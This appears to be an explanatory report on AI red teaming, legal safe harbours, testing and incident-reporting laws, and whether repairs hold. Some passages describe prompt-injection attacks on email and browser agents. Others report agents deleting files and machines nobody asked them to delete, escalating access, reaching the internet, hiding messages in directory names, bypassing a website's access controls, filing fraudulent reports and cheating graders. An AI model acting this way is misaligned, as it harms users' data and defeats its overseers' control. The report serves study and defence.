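One objection is that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people did, not on who they said they were, so someone who obtained malware and used it would have broken the rules and could not claim protection. This answer works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for account suspensions, because a company watching someone extract instructions for a weapon has to act before it knows what the person will do with them.

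Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse of the access they grant. Alternatively, companies could review account suspensions through an open appeals process. Vetting would reduce the risk of abuse, but it would favour people with institutional connections, and an independent artist might struggle to find a sponsor. An appeals process would be open to everyone, though a researcher might lose weeks of work while waiting.

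Companies have since adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading an early draft. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* explains that the new safe harbour complements a 2022 version for conventional software. It protects testers only at organisations that adopt it, so testers still have to read each company's policy before they begin.

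US law also protects some kinds of testing better than others. Security researchers have an exemption from the copyright rule against bypassing encryption, and a federal policy against charging them under the anti-hacking law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that someone who bypasses encryption to study a system for other purposes, such as finding bias, probably still breaks the copyright rule.

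Companies make a stronger promise when they sign the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). They commit to giving independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. The companies must not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or for publishing what they find. Evaluators lose this protection if, for example, they deliberately disrupt the service or use their findings to make threats. A company can delay publication for at most 30 business days, except where disclosure would seriously increase the risk.

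But companies choose these evaluators using their own published criteria, and the chapter covers only the most serious risks. It would probably not protect a student who finds that a chatbot insults Yoruba speakers.

### Legal duties to test, report and publish

A law can require a company to test its model without requiring it to show anyone the results. As of late 2026, the main rules for developers of the most powerful models divide as follows.

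| Rule | Testing | Reporting to authorities | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, for companies that sign | Up-to-date evaluations, with outside evaluators unless an exception applies | A full report around release; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| California, since January 2026 | Whatever the company's own safety framework sets out | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The framework, and a report on each new model |
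| New York, from January 2027 | As in California | Critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | As in California |
| Illinois, from January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit of compliance | As in New York | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit |

The three state rows are based on KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), and the Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law in March 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026).

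The EU asks for the most detail. Companies can sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act, though signing isn't conclusive proof. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies to only a small number of providers. The chapter lists red teaming as one of several acceptable test methods, but also requires some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the final text kept independent outside evaluation despite earlier talk of removing it.

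The full report goes to the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission. It must explain how the company ran and scored its evaluations and include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant one. The AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can show an official what a test looked like, but they are a poor way to find failures. If 10% of the replies were harmful, five random samples would include a harmful one only 41% of the time. The public gets a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

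The state laws leave the choice of tests largely to the developer. Each large developer must write, follow and publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. In California, the report on each new model must summarise the results of these assessments and describe any outsiders' involvement, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Illinois is the first state to require independent annual audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York dropped the audit requirement from its final law. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, so a company might pass by promising only weak tests and running them.

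Most failures that red teams find fall outside the state laws. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and their main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An email assistant leaking a customer's records wouldn't meet that definition, though privacy law might apply. Even a dangerous jailbreak usually isn't a reportable incident if a red team finds it before anyone is harmed. The EU's AI Office should learn of such a jailbreak from the developer's full report, but a state agency might see only a published summary.

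Reports to authorities also often stay confidential. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the state will publish a report on incidents, but CalMatters (2025) says it will be anonymised, so readers won't learn which models were involved. Companies can also redact what they regard as trade secrets from their published documents. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report more candidly, but it also keeps customers from learning which models to avoid.

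Federal law could still change these duties. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026. One pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of the bill's sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand, according to *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The bill's fate may determine whether the Illinois audits begin.

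### When the test turns out to be faulty

None of these disclosures helps much if the test itself went wrong and nobody tells the client. In the incidents of summer 2026, evaluators and developers discovered faults in test environments long after some of the runs had ended. A commentary in SC Media argues that contracts usually require notice only if something goes wrong in the client's own test. It proposes three additions:

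- **A record of every run.** It would include the date, the version of the test software, the internet access that was really available, the permitted targets, and the model and safeguards in use.
- **Notice of later discoveries.** The evaluator would have to tell a client about any serious fault in an environment that the client's runs had used, even if the fault came to light during another client's test.
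- **A right to have old runs checked.** The client could ask the evaluator which of its past runs had used the faulty set-up.

Keeping a record of each run matters for results as well as security. Suppose a company asks an evaluator to attack its email assistant with the outgoing-mail filter switched off. Of 1,000 attacks, 30 succeed, so the evaluator reports a 3% success rate. Three months later, the evaluator discovers that the filter had stayed on in 400 of the runs and blocked every leak. All 30 successes came from the other 600 runs, so the correct rate is 5%. With a record of each run, the evaluator can correct the figure in minutes. Without one, the company knows only that the reported rate is too low, and it may have to pay for a new test.

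The proposal comes from one commentator and hasn't been tried. Most of its cost would come from storing and searching records. Evaluators may worry that notices would expose other clients, but a notice only needs to list the affected runs, the dates and the safeguard that failed. It is harder to decide which faults are serious enough to report. If the threshold is too low, clients will receive so many notices that they stop reading them. If evaluators alone choose the threshold, they may set it just high enough to avoid reporting embarrassing faults.

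Under the EU code, a developer has to update its report to the AI Office if it has reason to think its risk assessment was materially inaccurate. The code binds developers, not the evaluators they hire, so a contract has to require the evaluator to tell the developer if it finds such a reason. The contract should also specify how long the evaluator must keep its records. The code requires developers to keep their descriptions of evaluations for at least ten years after a model's release, but an evaluator that deletes its logs after three months couldn't tell whether a fault it found in the fourth month had affected anyone.

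## Whether red teaming makes systems safer

Red teaming reduces harm only if someone fixes the failures it finds and the fixes still work when attackers change their approach. A developer can commission an excellent exercise, read the report and release the product unchanged, in which case the exercise hasn't protected anyone.

Testing can find a failure without stopping a release, as when OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes took destructive actions nobody had requested and released it with a warning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) describes a case inside the company in which a user allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When Sol couldn't find them where it looked, it chose three others without asking, stopped their running programs and deleted working files. OpenAI forecast that Sol would take such serious unrequested actions more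 often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely, and advised people to supervise it on long coding tasks. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an incident database, later recorded reports that Sol had deleted users' files and entire databases. The reports can't show how common these losses were.

### From a finding to a repair

Suppose a red team finds that hidden text in an email makes a company's email assistant send customer records to a stranger. The company first rates the severity, which determines how soon it must act. OpenAI, for example, grades its agents' misbehaviour from 0 to 4. This leak would probably be level 3, which covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading private data to an unapproved service.

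The finding then needs to be assigned to someone who can fix the problem. If the company uses another company's model, its engineers can't retrain it, but they can make the assistant ask an employee for approval before it writes to a new address. This may be better than retraining, because it works even when the attack succeeds in manipulating the model.

A developer that controls both the model and the product can repair both. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a red-teaming attack on the company's browser agent. An attack program planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks of this kind, strengthened the safeguards around it and sent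 the update to all Atlas users. The company gives no count of attacks on users before and after the update, so the case shows that red teaming led to a repair but not that fewer people came to harm.

### Why the original prompt is a poor retest

If the hidden text in the email called itself an "audit request", an engineer might add a filter for that phrase. The original attack would then fail every time and the company would close the finding, but an attacker who wrote "compliance check" instead would still succeed. A company that judges engineers by whether the original prompt still works rewards the quickest patch. A repair can also look successful by chance, because an attack that works only occasionally may fail every retest even if nothing has changed.

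A better retest uses new variants that change the wording, the language and the place where the text is hidden. The team should withhold some of them from the engineers. Suppose that 30 of 50 shared variants worked before the repair and only 2 work afterwards, while the number that work among 50 withheld variants falls only from 30 to 25. The repair then blocks nearly all the variants the engineers saw but leaves most of the weakness in place.

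OpenAI faced this problem in practice in July 2026, when its agents were misusing an internal package service. OpenAI says its security team blocked a route the agents had used to gain administrator access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service by 8 July. The same day, the agents found another way onto the internet and recreated their message board by writing messages into directory names. Repeating the old attack would probably have shown that the repair worked without revealing the new route.

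### Checking what the repair broke

Preventing the email assistant from sending email would be the surest way to stop it leaking records, but it would also block harmless requests. After a repair, a team therefore has to rerun ordinary tasks as well as the attacks. If the assistant completed 480 of 500 harmless requests before the repair and completes 410 afterwards, the company has to decide whether the extra safety is worth completing 70 fewer.

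Updates can also undo earlier fixes, so Schwartz and colleagues suggest repeating red teaming periodically to check for this. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 (0.83 versus 0.88) on a test of whether coding agents avoid overwriting a user's changes. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful about this, but it trained GPT-5.6 to work more independently without them.

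After release, the company should keep looking for leaks and blocked attempts, because real attackers will write variants that nobody tested. OpenAI plans to update its own tests with the methods it sees outside attackers use.

### What GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6

GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacking model, is the best-documented case of red teaming changing a later model. OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training. On the company's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, where attacks are typed into the conversation instead of planted in a document, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier.

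How safe GPT-5.6 looks depends heavily on which attacks are counted:

| Attacks | Share that worked on GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, averaged over all attempts | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's attacks in a rerun of the 2025 prompt-injection contest | Under 4% |
| Known injections in search results and other tool replies | 9% |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% |
| Several sets of attacks and tasks withheld from training | 11% to just under 50%, depending on the set |

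The 0.05% and 23% success rates can both be right. The 0.05% is an average that includes weak attacks, while the 23%, reported by MIT Technology Review, covers attacks chosen for their strength. If 20 out of 10,000 attacks were strong, and 23% of those worked while all the others failed, the overall rate would be 0.046%. The strong set may also include indirect attacks, which are planted in material the model reads. More than 90% of the strong attacks had worked on GPT-5, so the improvement is large, but attackers will use the ones that still work.

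Other changes between models could explain part of the improvement. A smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues gives cleaner evidence. They trained models against three kinds of attacker and tested them on attacks withheld from training. The models trained against an attacker that was also learning improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5.6 had become safer only by doing less. It found that the training caused no loss of general ability and no excessive refusals. OpenAI's separate safeguards against hacking block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, but the company admits that they also obstruct harmless users, who can retry on a less capable model.

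Training a model against one attacker gives less assurance that it will resist unfamiliar ones. GPT-Red had little training in conversational jailbreaks, and in OpenAI's test of such jailbreaks, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI treats that test as a rough guide, but the result suggests that resistance to injections didn't carry over to these jailbreaks.

Evidence from independent attackers is limited. None of the human attacks from the 2025 contest worked on GPT-5.6, although a grading error made one appear to succeed. But people wrote those attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them to the new one.

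### Measuring the defenders and measuring the test

Schwartz and colleagues point to three information security measures for judging effectiveness but don't define them. The table gives common definitions and adds two measures that are more informative about red teaming itself.

| Measure | Meaning | Example | What it assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident detection rate | Share of incidents that the defenders notice | They notice 8 of 10, or 80% | The defenders |
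| Time to detect | Time from the start of an incident until someone notices | A leak starts on Monday and staff notice on Thursday, three days later | The defenders |
| Mean time to recovery | Average time from detection until the system works normally again | Recoveries of 2, 4 and 12 hours average 6 hours | The defenders |
| Serious findings fixed | Share of serious findings whose repair passes a retest | 9 of 12, or 75% | The repair process |
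| Missed incidents | Share of later incidents caused by failures that testing had not found | 3 of 5, or 60% | The test |

A company with quick security staff could do well on the first three measures even after a useless red-teaming exercise. The detection rate has another weakness, because nobody can count unnoticed incidents. A red team can avoid this problem by staging, say, ten attacks and counting how many the defenders catch.

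Time to detect depends on which dates a company uses. In OpenAI's July incident, agents left their first message for each other on 12 May, reached the internet on 26 May and ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. The alert that led OpenAI to the intrusion came on 19 July, which was 68, 54 or 8 days later, depending on the starting date. But an internal team had seen the message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff decided the evaluation could continue. Measured from the first message to the first sighting of the board, detection took only about two weeks, though detecting a problem quickly helps little if nobody acts on it.

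Recovery time can similarly make a company look better than it should. The package service failed on 4 July and OpenAI had rebuilt it by 8 July, but the agents were already misusing it again.

Good public data on repairs is scarce. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* reports that 38% of language-model vulnerabilities in a 2026 study by Cobalt had been fixed, the lowest share for any type of system in the study. Cobalt sells security testing, so it benefits from alarming results, and the figure covers all vulnerabilities, not just serious ones. The average time to fix a language-model vulnerability rose from 19 to 36 days in a year, though this presumably leaves out the 62% still open. Cobalt attributes the rise to flaws that are harder to fix, so it doesn't necessarily mean that teams became slower.

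The missed-incident share can also mislead. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, fixes them all and later has two incidents, each caused by a different flaw that testing missed. Its share is 100%. Another team finds two flaws and fixes neither. It later has ten incidents, five caused by those two flaws and five by five others that testing missed, so its share is only 50%. A company should therefore also report the percentage of all flaws known so far that it found before release. By that measure, the first team found 40 of 42 flaws (95%) and the second found 2 of 7 (29%).

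### Did earlier testing cover OpenAI's incidents?

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Several happened during training or testing, so not all of them are failures that a red team missed before a product's release. They still show several ways testing can miss a problem.

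Sometimes there was no suitable test. OpenAI didn't build an evaluation of whether models attack the systems around them during hacking exercises until after the Hugging Face intrusion. It also wasn't running the monitors that read its models' reasoning on the evaluations involved in the intrusion.

In another case, the automated grader was unreliable. An agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Forlini reports that the grader marked some of the agent's responses as correct and others as incorrect. In October, a different grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation.

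A missed failure can also make the next model worse, because developers use graders' scores in training. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argues that OpenAI's graders probably rewarded cheating they failed to detect, which made it more likely to happen again. OpenAI's own investigation supports this with an example from one training task, in which an agent was rewarded after exploiting a flaw to copy the program it was meant to recreate.

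OpenAI accepts part of the blame. Its alignment research lead, Kai Chen, said that models had advanced faster than expected but that the company could also improve its practices (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation, and blocked models from accessing the live internet during both.

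Nobody can yet calculate the share of the incidents that testing missed, because the total is still uncertain. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI has told more than a hundred organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The company is still searching about 50 petabytes of data for more cases and expects this to take months.
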